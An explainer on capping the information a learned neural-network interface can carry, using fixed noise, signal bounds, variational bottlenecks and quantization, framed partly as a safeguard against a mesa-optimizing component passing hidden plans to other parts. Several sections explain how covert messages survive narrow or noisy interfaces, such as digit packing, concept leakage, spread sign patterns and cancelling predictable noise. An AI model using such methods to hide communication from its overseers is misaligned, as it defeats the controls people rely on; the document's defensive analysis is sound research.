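# Limiting how much information a learned interface can carry: noise, variational bottlenecks and quantization

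## Why a narrow interface of real numbers does not limit information

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Designers often build a network in parts. An encoder converts the input, such as a photograph, a sensor log or a paragraph of text, into a short list of numbers, and a decoder computes the answer from that list alone. The list is the interface between the two parts. A designer may want it narrow to compress data, to see what the encoder has found, or to keep the encoder from passing on more than the decoder needs.

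One reason to restrict what passes through an interface is safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the word mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself runs a search, scoring possible outputs or plans against an objective represented inside it. That objective is a product of training and can differ from the one the designer trained on. Hubinger and colleagues use the word for the network itself, not for a small agent living inside it. In a model made of several trained parts, one part could be such a network, and a designer would then want to know whether its plans can reach the other parts. Even ten real numbers can hold any amount of information, so a limit on what passes between the parts has to come from something other than how many numbers the interface has.

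### Measuring information

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy extends the measure to any variable X with a countable set of outcomes:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a whole number drawn uniformly from 0 to 7 has 3 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

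Mutual information is the amount by which one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the average entropy of X that remains once Z is known. Suppose X is the number from 0 to 7 and Z indicates only whether it is odd or even. Knowing Z leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of entropy, so Z carries 1 bit about X. When X is the model's input and Z is the interface, I(X;Z) is the quantity to limit. It depends on how often each input occurs, and its largest value over all permitted input distributions is the capacity of the interface.

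The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they agree. Its value depends on their order: the divergence of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten from a fair coin is 0.53 bits, but in the reverse order it is 0.74 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of X and Z from the one they would have if they were independent. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) defines it in this form, which also works for continuous variables.

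Limiting how much information the interface Z carries about the input X also limits how much anything computed from Z can carry. By the data processing inequality, if the decoder's answer Ŷ depends on X only through Z, then I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z). For example, a decoder that receives only the word "odd" cannot work out whether the number was 3 or 5, however much computation it does.

### Packing several numbers into one

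A single real number can encode two others by alternating their digits. For example, 0.314 and 0.271 combine into 0.321741, and reading every other digit recovers each original. This also works for infinite decimals, given a fixed rule for choosing between equivalent forms such as 0.4999… and 0.5. Interleaving the result with a third number encodes three numbers in one, and repeating the process extends this to any finite count.

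A mathematician will object that neural networks cannot do this. With the usual building blocks a network computes a continuous function, one in which small changes of input make small changes of output, and interleaving is not continuous. The pair (0.499, 0.500) becomes 0.459090, while its close neighbour (0.500, 0.500) becomes 0.550000. A cleverer scheme would not help, since no continuous map from a square to a line gives every point of the square its own value. (Take one point out of a square and the rest still hangs together; take an inner point out of a line segment and it falls into two pieces.)

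The objection is correct but matters little in practice. It concerns all the infinitely many points of the square, whereas a trained network receives finitely many inputs and has to distinguish them only well enough for its task. Suppose two numbers a and b each have three decimal digits. There are a million such pairs, and the encoder z = a + b/1000 gives each pair its own value. For example, 0.314 and 0.271 become 0.314271. This encoder is a simple weighted sum, which a single neuron can compute. Collisions still exist, as the theorem requires. The pair 0.3141 and 0.171 also maps to 0.314271, but it is not one of the million pairs because 0.3141 has four digits.

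Decoding b from z requires a very steep function. Neighbouring values of z are a millionth apart, and where b rolls over from 0.999 to 0.000, the decoder's output has to change by almost 1 across that gap, which takes a slope of about a million. Large weights can produce this slope. Training may never find them, but the architecture allows them, so a guarantee has to account for them. The scheme is also fragile, because an error of half a millionth in z is enough to corrupt the last digit of b.

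### Infinite mutual information in deterministic networks

Information theory also shows that a single real number can carry unlimited information. Let X be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the interface copy it, so that Z = X. If we divide the range into two equal cells, knowing which cell Z is in gives 1 bit about X. With 1,024 cells it gives 10 bits, and each doubling of the number of cells adds another bit. The mutual information between continuous variables is the least upper bound over all such partitions, which is infinite here. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses increasingly fine partitions to prove more generally that two continuous variables have infinite mutual information if they are linked by a function on some open region.

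Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the mutual information between a deep network's input and hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights, under three conditions. The network must be deterministic, meaning that it adds no randomness. The input distribution must have a continuous component whose density is continuous on a compact set. Finally, the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum, must either have a strictly positive, continuous slope, like tanh and sigmoid, or stretch and shrink distances only within fixed factors, like leaky ReLU.

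The theorem does not cover step functions or the ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU layer can map many inputs to one value, and for some weights its information is finite. A designer cannot rely on this, because the information is infinite for other weights in the same network.

The information is infinite whether there is one hidden neuron or a thousand. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy trace this to the network's ability to encode the input in "arbitrarily fine variations" of a layer's values, even where deeper layers have fewer neurons. The number of dimensions therefore does not determine how many bits can pass.

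When the set of inputs is finite, the mutual information between the input and a layer is finite too, but the layer's width still makes no difference. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that with tanh or sigmoid neurons, this mutual information equals the full entropy of the input for almost all choices of weights. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) found the same in an experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. Their small classifier had 4,096 equally likely inputs, which gave an input entropy of 12 bits, and layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. Computed at full machine precision, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training. It dropped only in the last and smallest layers near the end of training, when some tanh outputs were so close to their limits that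 they were rounded to the same number.

An infinite value describes what some decoder could recover in principle, but a given decoder may use far less. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with Gaussian noise added inside the hidden layers. The networks averaged 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Recognising digits evidently does not need the finest variations in the hidden values, which leaves those variations free to carry a message the designer does not want.

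### The ceiling that computers impose

Computers store real numbers with a finite number of digits. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) therefore works mainly with a finite set of inputs, which covers any realistic implementation and keeps mutual information finite. Saxe and colleagues note that storing each neuron's output in single precision, a common 32-bit format, amounts to sorting it into roughly 2³² bins.

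Ten such numbers have at most 2³²⁰ joint states, so they carry at most 320 bits per use, enough for forty characters of plain text at eight bits each. Most tasks require far less. Choosing among ten digit classes takes 3.3 bits, and telling apart all 10,000 images in the standard test set of handwritten digits takes 13.3 bits. A single 32-bit number could give a different label to each of more than four billion inputs.

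### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Some designs depend on each interface value having only one meaning. A concept bottleneck model predicts named human concepts from the input, then predicts its answer from those concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which credits the architecture to Koh and colleagues, gives the example of diagnosing Parkinson's from accelerometer readings through a concept such as "increased tremors". A doctor can inspect the concept, correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. In most such models the interface values are graded scores, called soft concepts, rather than yes-or-no values, called hard concepts. Ten hard concepts carry at most 10 bits, while ten soft concepts in 32-bit format can carry up to 320.

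Leakage is information in the interface beyond its labelled meaning. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute it to the training objective, which rewards each component for predicting its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. As in digit packing, the leading digit can encode the concept while the remaining digits carry anything else. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage can occur even when the encoder is not trained on the final task.

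Researchers define leakage in different ways. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that soft concepts ĉ give about the label y once the hard concepts c are known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) similarly uses the term task leakage when a concept's representation carries more information about the label than the true concept does. These measures suit studies of accuracy, but they are too narrow for hidden messages, because a message unrelated to the label would score zero. The broader definition of Almudévar and colleagues suits hidden messages better because it covers any input information that the concepts do not explain.

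### Three ways to impose a limit

Amjad and Geiger wanted to use mutual information as a training objective but could not because it was infinite. They proposed adding noise, replacing the objective with a better-behaved one, or making the representation discrete. The same three changes can limit how much information an interface carries.

Noise blurs together values that are closer than its width. Goldfeld and colleagues describe the information that survives as roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. For Gaussian noise, the signal-to-noise ratio (signal power divided by noise variance) determines the exact maximum. Noise limits information only if the signal is also bounded, because otherwise training can enlarge the signal until the noise no longer matters.

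In a variational information bottleneck, the encoder outputs a probability distribution, and the model samples the interface values from it. Training adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a weight β times the average KL divergence, over the inputs, between the encoder's distribution and a reference distribution. This average KL divergence, called the rate, is never smaller than the mutual information between those inputs and the interface values.

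Quantization rounds each value to one of a finite set of levels. Ten values with four levels each have 4¹⁰ joint states, so together they can carry at most 20 bits.

Any method meant to limit the information an interface carries has to operate inside the running model. Saxe and colleagues stress that when researchers bin a network's values only to measure information, the network still uses the unrounded values. Such binning therefore limits only the measured information, not what the interface can carry.

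Quantization sets a hard cap on information. An interface with 2²⁰ states can carry at most 20 bits per use, whatever the weights, inputs or training objective. Fixed noise on a bounded signal also sets a hard cap. The variational penalty alone sets no maximum, so training will still send information through the interface wherever this reduces the task loss by more than it increases the penalty.

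The penalty weight β also doesn't reliably control how much information the interface carries. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) compares maximising I(Y;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ r with maximising I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z). In the second problem, when the input fully determines the label Y, copying the label into the interface is optimal for every β between 0 and 1. With ten equally common classes, the interface carries 3.3 bits at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.9, and nothing at any β above 1. A designer who wants 2 bits can't reliably get them by choosing β. The penalty also applies to an average over inputs, so an encoder whose output diverges from the reference distribution by 300 bits on one input in a thousand adds only 0.3 bits to the rate.

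## Calculating the capacity of a noisy interface

An encoder can pack two numbers into one only if the decoder receives every digit intact. Suppose the model adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to an interface value before the decoder reads it. If the encoder chooses between 0.500 and 0.501, the decoder might receive 0.56 in either case. Even the best possible decoder identifies the right value only 50.2% of the time. With values 0.2 apart it succeeds 84% of the time, and with values 0.6 apart 99.9%. The encoder therefore has to space its values widely relative to the noise, and only a few such values fit in a limited range.

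### One real number with Gaussian noise

Let s be the value that the encoder produces, called the signal, and let n be Gaussian noise with variance σ², independent of s. The decoder receives z = s + n. If the signal's power, meaning the average of s², is at most P, the capacity in bits per use is

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, derived this result for continuous signals such as radio waves. Their capacity is W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second, where W is the bandwidth, P the signal power and N the noise power. *The Capacity of the Band-Limited Gaussian Channel* (1966) explains that such a signal amounts to 2W real numbers per second, so each number can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

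The derivation uses differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables:

h(Z) = −∫ p(z) log₂ p(z) dz

Differential entropy can be negative and depends on the units of z, but the difference between two such entropies is meaningful. Once the signal s is known, the only uncertainty left in the received value z comes from the noise. The mutual information between s and z is therefore h(Z) − h(N), the entropy of the received value minus the entropy of the noise.

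The designer fixes the second term, the noise entropy, which is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) for Gaussian noise, so the encoder can raise only the first. Because signal and noise are independent, the average of z² is at most P + σ². Among all distributions with that average square, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)). Subtracting the noise entropy gives the capacity formula. The encoder reaches this maximum only when its signal is Gaussian with variance P.

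Xie, in lecture notes on information theory, reaches the same formula by counting spheres. Over k uses in a row, with k large, the received values form a point in k dimensions that almost always lies inside a ball of radius √(k(P + σ²)). For each sequence the encoder might send, noise scatters the received point over a smaller ball of radius √(kσ²). The large ball has room for about (1 + P/σ²)^(k/2) small ones, and taking the logarithm and dividing by k gives C.

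| Signal-to-noise ratio P/σ² | Typical signal size, in noise standard deviations | Capacity per real number | Noiseless levels that carry as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 bits | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1 bit | 2 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 2 bits | 4 |
| 255 | 16.0 | 4 bits | 16 |

At high signal-to-noise ratios, each additional bit requires about four times as much power. At low ratios, capacity is nearly proportional to power and equals about 0.72 bits times the ratio.

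Gaussian noise gives the lowest capacity for a given variance. For other kinds of noise, Shannon bounded the capacity using the entropy power N₁, the variance of Gaussian noise with the same differential entropy. N₁ never exceeds the actual variance N, and the capacity lies between ½ log₂(1 + P/N₁) and ½ log₂((P + N)/N₁). For noise distributed uniformly over an interval, N is 1.42 times N₁, so the capacity can be up to about a quarter of a bit per number higher than with Gaussian noise of the same variance.

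### Limiting the signal as well as adding noise

Noise alone does not limit the capacity, because C grows without bound as P grows. If the signal-to-noise ratio starts at 1, an encoder that multiplies its signal by 1,000 raises the capacity from 0.5 bits to almost 10. A designer can limit either the signal's average power or its peak.

An average-power limit depends on which inputs the model receives. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and 99% of training inputs produce a signal of zero while the other 1% produce signals with an average power of 100. The average power over all training inputs is then 1, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.5 bits. If the same network later receives only the rare inputs, the average power is 100 and the limit is 3.3 bits.

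A peak limit requires |s| ≤ A for every input. A designer can enforce it, for example with a layer that clips every value to between −A and A. The limit then holds for all weights and all inputs, including inputs chosen to defeat it. Since s² never exceeds A², average power is also at most A², so ½ log₂(1 + A²/σ²) is a cap for any distribution of inputs.

The true capacity under a peak limit is lower than the average-power formula gives, because reaching that value requires a Gaussian signal, which would sometimes exceed A. Shannon obtained only bounds and limiting cases for this constraint, which he said "does not work out as well mathematically". For weak signals, the peak limit barely reduces capacity. When A equals the noise standard deviation, an encoder that sends only +A or −A achieves 0.49 bits, compared with 0.5 from the formula. For strong signals, the capacity approaches ½ log₂(0.23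 A²/σ²), about one bit below the formula.

Smith proved in 1971 that when a signal sent through Gaussian noise must stay between −A and +A, the best signal takes only finitely many values. Dytso, Yagli and colleagues review this result and later work in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (2019). Sending +A and −A with equal probability is optimal as long as A is at most about 1.67 noise standard deviations. From there up to about 2.79, the best signal also uses zero. In several dimensions, with a limit on the length of the signal vector, the best signal lies on finitely many concentric spheres.

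It is still unknown how many values a larger range requires. At ten noise standard deviations, the bounds of Dytso and colleagues allow anything from 5 values to about 4,100. They conjectured that the number grows in proportion to A, but Wang (2025) proved in *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel* that it grows faster. Numerical experiments have not settled the rate. Wang notes that each research group found a different one, and attributes this to the extreme precision that the calculation needs. A designer does not need to know the number of values, because the cap holds for every signal within the range.

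### Many dimensions

When the noise is independent in each dimension, the total information is at most the sum over dimensions. Independence matters here. If the model added the same noise value to every coordinate, the decoder could subtract one coordinate from another and recover their difference exactly. With d dimensions, each with signal power P and independent noise of variance σ², the capacity is

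C = (d/2) log₂(1 + P/σ²)

A very noisy interface can carry a lot of information if it is wide. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, one coordinate carries 0.007 bits, so nobody looking at it alone would notice a message. But 4,096 such coordinates together carry about 29 bits.

The decoder recovers this information by adding up many weak signals. Suppose the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder and decoder share a fixed pattern of 4,096 plus and minus signs. To send "yes", the encoder sets each coordinate to 0.1 times its sign, and to send "no", it sets each to -0.1 times its sign. The decoder multiplies each received coordinate by its sign and adds the products. The signal contributes plus or minus 409.6 to the sum, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only 64 because independent errors largely cancel. The decoder gets the answer wrong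 less than once in ten billion uses.

What happens as the interface widens depends on what the designer limits. A separate limit on each coordinate lets the cap grow in proportion to d. A limit on the norm (the length of the whole signal vector, written ‖s‖) makes the coordinates share a fixed amount of power. If the norm is at most A, equal sharing gives the cap

C ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + A²/(dσ²))

For a norm of 8 and unit noise, this allows 12.7 bits with 8 dimensions, 32 bits with 64 and 45.8 bits with 4,096. Adding dimensions never raises the total above A²/(2σ²) nats, which is 46.2 bits here.

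### Capacity as a worst case over inputs

The formulas so far depend on the details of additive noise. Another expression gives the capacity of any interface. Let p(z|x) be the distribution of the interface values when the model's input is x, and let r(z) be a reference distribution that does not depend on x. Then

C = min over r of max over x of D(p(z|x)‖r)

The maximum is over all permitted inputs. Dytso and colleagues call this a dual characterisation of capacity, which replaces the search for the best input distribution with a search for the best reference distribution.

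The half of the identity that a designer needs takes only a few lines to prove. Choose any distribution of inputs, and let p(z) be the resulting overall distribution of interface values. For any r,

average over x of D(p(z|x)‖r) = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r)

The last term is never negative, so the mutual information is at most the average divergence, which is at most the largest divergence for any single input. This holds for every input distribution, so if D(p(z|x)‖r) ≤ B for every permitted input, the capacity is at most B.

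The other half is that some r makes this bound exact. This r is the overall output distribution that a capacity-achieving input distribution produces. The capacity can be pictured as the radius of the smallest ball that contains every p(z|x), with r at its centre and KL divergence in place of distance. If the capacity-achieving distribution gives an input x positive probability, then p(z|x) lies on the ball's surface.

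Suppose the encoder sends 0 or 1 and the model flips the bit one time in ten. For each input, the output distribution is a 90–10 coin, whose divergence from a fair coin is 0.53 bits. A fair coin is the best reference by symmetry, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. With a 60–40 coin as the reference, the divergence is 0.33 bits for one input and 0.79 for the other. The designer could then guarantee only that the interface carries at most 0.79 bits, which is a valid bound but looser than 0.53.

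#### A 64-dimensional example

Consider an interface with 64 dimensions, a signal of norm at most 8, and independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Let r be a Gaussian centred on zero with variance v in each coordinate. For noise variance σ², the KL divergence between the two Gaussians is, in nats,

D = ½ [(dσ² + ‖s‖²)/v − d + d ln(v/σ²)]

With v = 2 and a signal at the maximum norm, this becomes

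D = ½ [(64 + 64)/2 − 64 + 64 ln 2] = 32 ln 2 nats = 32 bits

The divergence depends on the signal only through its norm, so it is 32 bits for every input whose signal has norm 8. Shorter signals have a smaller divergence, down to 8.9 bits for a signal of zero. No permitted input has a divergence above 32 bits, so the capacity is at most 32 bits.

The choice v = 2 matches the average square of each received coordinate when the signal has its full norm, since the noise contributes 1 and the signal contributes 64/64 = 1. Other choices give looser caps, such as 46.2 bits for v = 1 and 40.9 bits for v = 4. The cap holds even with a poor reference distribution, which is useful when the best one is unknown. With v = 2 the cap is nearly exact, since signals spread evenly over the sphere of radius 8 carry about 31.97 bits.

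The bound has to hold for every permitted input. A low rate is not enough, because the rate averages the same divergence over inputs.

#### A tighter cap for one bounded number

The same method improves on the average-power formula when a single number has a peak limit. McKellips obtained a simple cap that follows from a reference distribution that is flat between −A and A and has half of a Gaussian bell attached at each end:

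C ≤ log₂(1 + 2A/√(2πeσ²)) ≈ log₂(1 + 0.48 A/σ)

Wang explains, using earlier work by Zhang, that for strong signals the best output distribution is close to uniform except near the ends of the range.

For an interface value between 0 and 1, the distance from the centre of the range to either end is A = 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, McKellips' bound gives a capacity of at most 1.77 bits, compared with 2.35 from the average-power formula. The digit-packing encoder needed about 20 bits to distinguish its million pairs. *Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels* (2015) tightens McKellips' bound using the dual expression, to within 0.1 bits of the true capacity at every signal-to-noise ratio.

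### What a cap means for one message

Suppose the encoder wants to tell the decoder which of M equally likely messages to act on. Fano's inequality relates the probability e of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains once the decoder has read the interface:

H(message | Z) ≤ H(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

Here H(e) is the entropy of a coin flip that lands heads with probability e, which is at most 1 bit. The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to correct the guess. It takes up to 1 bit to report whether the guess was wrong and, if it was, up to log₂(M − 1) more bits to identify the right message.

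If an interface carries 5 bits of mutual information about one of 2²⁰ equally likely messages, at least 15 of the message's 20 bits of entropy remain after the decoder reads the interface. Fano's inequality then gives 15 ≤ 1 + 20e, where e is the decoder's error rate. So e is at least 0.7, and the decoder guesses correctly at most 30% of the time. Using the exact value of H(e) instead of its upper bound of 1 lowers this to 29.4%. In general, for M equally likely messages and an interface that carries C bits, the success rate is at most (C + 1)/log₂ M.

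A 30% chance is possible even though 5 bits can label only 32 of a million messages, because mutual information is averaged over the noise as well as the messages. For example, an interface that transmits the whole 20-bit message one time in four and a blank the rest of the time carries 5 bits on average, and the decoder succeeds 25% of the time. An interface with only 32 states also carries at most 5 bits, but its decoder succeeds at most once in 32,768 attempts. Capping mutual information at a given number of bits is therefore a weaker guarantee than limiting the interface to the number of states those bits can label.

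Fano's inequality offers little protection against short messages. The 32-bit cap in the 64-dimensional example limits the success rate for a 320-bit message to about one in ten, but puts no limit on the success rate for a 20-bit message. Even half a bit of mutual information allows a yes-or-no message to arrive correctly up to 89% of the time. One real number at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 comes close to this limit. If the encoder sends +1 or −1 with unit noise, the decoder is right 84% of the time.

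These figures also apply only if the messages are equally likely. If one message occurs 90% of the time, the decoder can always guess that message and be right 90% of the time without reading the interface.

### Reliable transmission over many uses

Shannon proved that, over long sequences of uses, a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired at any transmission rate below the capacity C. Above C, the frequency of errors cannot be reduced below some positive limit. In his construction, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a long, random, noise-like sequence for each possible message. The receiver compares what arrives with every agreed sequence and picks the closest. The probability of error approaches zero only as the sequences get longer.

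Capacity does not guarantee that a single use will be free of errors. One real number sent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 has a capacity of exactly 1 bit, yet a decoder that receives one bit as +√3 or −√3 with Gaussian noise of variance 1 gets it wrong about 4% of the time. Over many uses, an encoder and decoder with a shared code can remove nearly all such errors by sending slightly less than 1 bit per use, and the total they can send grows with the number of uses.

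A single use of a wide interface resembles a long sequence of uses of a narrow one, because a code can spread each message across the dimensions. The interface with 4,096 coordinates and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 allows 4,096 mutually orthogonal sign patterns. Including their negatives gives 8,192 messages, or 13 bits. A decoder that picks the pattern closest to what it receives errs less than 3% of the time. A single use can therefore carry at least 13 of the 29 bits of capacity fairly reliably, even though the noise in each coordinate is ten times as large as the signal.

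## Adding fixed noise and bounding the signal

The capacity formula turns a signal limit and a noise level into a number of bits. A designer who starts from the number of bits can solve the same formula for the noise. Suppose the interface has d dimensions, the budget is B bits per use, and the signal's norm never exceeds A. The noise variance in each coordinate is then

σ² = A² / (d (4^(B/d) − 1))

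With ten dimensions, a budget of 20 bits and a norm of at most √10, this gives σ² = 1/15, or a standard deviation of 0.26. Only the ratio of A to σ matters, so the designer can pick any convenient A.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the budget in bits per use.
2. Bound the signal after the encoder's last trained operation, so that no weights can enlarge it again.
3. Set the noise level from the formula and make it a constant that training cannot change.
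4. Train with the noise on, drawing a new independent value for every coordinate of every example. The noise does not depend on the weights, so gradients pass through the addition unchanged.
5. Keep the noise on when the model is in use.

Normalization, projection and clipping all bound the signal. Normalization rescales every signal to norm A. Projection shrinks signals longer than A and leaves shorter ones alone. Clipping limits each coordinate to a fixed range. Ten values clipped to between −1 and 1 have a norm of at most √10, so the noise level in the example suits them too. Normalization discards the signal's length, which loses little information in many dimensions but restricts a one-dimensional signal to two values, A and −A. Clipping has zero slope outside its range, so an encoder whose outputs start there receives no gradient to bring them back.

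Standard normalization layers often fail to bound the signal. Batch normalization, for example, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over a batch of training examples. This gives the batch unit variance, but one unusual example in a batch of 128 can still have a value of about 11. Many such layers also multiply the result by a trained gain, which can undo any bound.

*A Machine Learning Framework for Distributed Functional Compression over Wireless Channels* (Saidutta, Abdi and Fekri, 2022) compares three ways to respect a power limit when sensors send neural-network codes to a router by radio: normalizing the code for every input, adding its squared norm to the training loss, and training a variational information bottleneck. The paper's theoretical comparison favours the bottleneck loss because it approximates the ideal trade-off between error and information more tightly.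 But that result concerns training objectives, and only normalization ensures that no input's code exceeds the limit.

### The Bounded Information Rate VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a noisy interface, whose values are called latents. In the usual version the encoder also sets the noise level for each input, so the designer does not know in advance how many bits will pass. Braithwaite and Kleijn (2018), in *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders*, fixed the noise variance instead. Their model, the BIR-VAE, adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² < 1 to each encoder output and aims for latents that follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with variance 1 in every dimension. The signal then has variance 1 − σ², and the capacity formula simplifies to

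I = (d/2) log₂(1/σ²)

For a chosen number of bits I, the designer sets σ² = 4^(−I/d).

Each training step encodes a batch of images, adds new noise to the encoder's outputs and decodes the result, then updates the encoder and decoder together with a standard gradient method. The loss is the mean squared error of the reconstructions plus a weight λ times the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the latents and a standard Gaussian. The MMD compares two sets of samples using the average similarity of pairs within and between the sets, and it is zero when the underlying distributions are the same. The loss needs no separate term for mutual information, because both entropies in the mutual information are constant when the latents are standard Gaussian and the noise is fixed.

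Braithwaite and Kleijn tested the model on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, using two latents.

| Limit (bits per image) | Noise standard deviation | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52.73 | 52.89 |
| about 3 | 0.35 | 37.04 | 36.98 |
| about 7 | 0.09 | 27.78 | 29.79 |
| about 13.3 | 0.01 | 26.01 | 31.38 |

At 0 bits, the best the decoder can do is output the same average image every time. The first 3 bits reduce test error by 15.9 points, and the next 4 reduce it by another 7.2. Beyond 7 bits, training error still falls slightly but test error rises, which suggests that the model has begun to memorise details of its training images.

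Memorisation was much worse when they trained on only 600 images. InfoVAE, a comparison model whose minimum noise level allowed about 13.3 bits, had a training error of 10.88 but a test error of 60.54. The BIR-VAE at 3 bits had a higher training error, 29.38, but a lower test error, 41.46. Giving each of 600 images its own label takes only 9.2 bits, so InfoVAE's interface had enough capacity to identify every image.

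The number of latents mattered separately from the information limit. At about 33 bits, the model generated much sharper digits with five latents than with two. With two latents, raising the limit from 13.3 to 33 bits made little difference.

### Replacing the penalty with a hard bound

The BIR-VAE's limit holds only if the latents have unit variance, which the MMD penalty encourages but doesn't guarantee. A weight of λ = 1,000 was enough in most of the experiments, but at about 3 bits Braithwaite and Kleijn had to raise it to 10,000 to keep the latents close to a standard Gaussian, probably because a larger signal helps the decoder more when the noise is heavier. At this setting the signal should have a variance of 0.875, and doubling all the encoder's outputs would raise the limit from 3 bits to 4.9.

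The penalty also applies only to batches of training images, so nothing prevents the encoder from producing an enormous output for an image unlike any of them.

A hard norm bound solves both problems. Before adding the noise, the model projects the encoder's output onto a ball of radius A = √(d(1 − σ²)), which is 1.32 for two latents at 3 bits. With this radius, the capacity formula again gives (d/2) log₂(1/σ²), but the cap now holds for every input distribution and every value of λ. A designer can still keep the MMD term so that the decoder can generate new images from random latents.

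In two dimensions, a bounded encoder carries somewhat less than the nominal 3 bits, because a Gaussian signal with the intended variance would exceed this radius 37% of the time. The loss shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

Fixing the noise matters as much as bounding the signal. *The Variational InfoMax Learning Objective* (Crescimanna and Graham, 2020) applied a similar MMD penalty to a classifier and reported an error of 1.10% on MNIST, compared with 1.13% for a variational information bottleneck, a difference of three test images. Its encoder has two outputs for each latent, as encoders that set their own noise levels usually do. If this one does, even latents that matched the Gaussian perfectly would not cap the information, because the encoder could shrink the noise towards zero and spread out its signal to compensate.

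### Signals that outgrow the noise

Training tends to enlarge a signal that has no bound. Braithwaite and Kleijn explain that a VAE reconstructs its training images best when the latents of different images do not overlap, so maximising the likelihood drives them apart. They also note that an encoder can reproduce the effect of variable noise by rescaling its outputs. Fixed noise on an unbounded signal therefore limits the information no better than noise whose level the encoder sets.

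Adding noise to the model's input, before any trained weights, also prevents the model from overpowering the noise with larger weights. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks on noisy images and noted that larger encoder weights amplify the noise as much as the signal. By the data processing inequality, anything computed from the noisy input carries no more information about the original input than the noisy input does. But this limit is loose because inputs contain many values. Their images had 3,072 values, which can carry 1,536 bits at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, so a tight limit requires noise at the interface.

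### Missing or predictable noise

Many methods add noise only during training, and software libraries commonly turn it off in evaluation mode. If the decoder then reads the unrounded signal, the cap on information no longer holds. Accuracy tests are a poor check for this, because a decoder trained on noisy values often works just as well on clean ones. A better check is to send the same input through the model many times and compare the received values. The difference between any two should have a variance of 2σ² in each coordinate.

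Some systems can safely remove the noise at test time because they replace it with another limit. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) trains agents that exchange symbols. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the senders' outputs during training. At test time, each sender transmits only its highest-scoring symbol, so the number of symbols limits how much information it can send.

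Averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove it. If the encoder runs 16 times on one input with new noise each time, and the decoder averages the outputs, the signal-to-noise ratio rises sixteenfold. For one real number with a ratio of 15, this raises the cap from 2 bits to almost 4. Every run therefore has to count as a separate use in the budget.

The noise must also be unpredictable. Computers usually produce it with a pseudo-random generator, which computes a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed. A decoder that can reproduce the sequence can subtract the noise and recover the exact signal, and an encoder that knows the noise in advance can cancel it before transmission. The capacity formula doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the noise is independent of the signal and unknown to the decoder.

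A network is unlikely to learn to imitate a modern random number generator by gradient descent, but programming mistakes can let it remove the noise without doing so. If the code resets the seed before every use, the model adds the same noise vector each time, and the decoder can cancel it with a constant offset. Seeds derived from the input or a visible step counter create a similar risk, especially if the decoder can run ordinary code. The remedy is to draw the noise after the encoder has finished, from a cryptographically secure generator whose state neither the encoder nor the decoder can read.

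### Dropout and multiplicative noise

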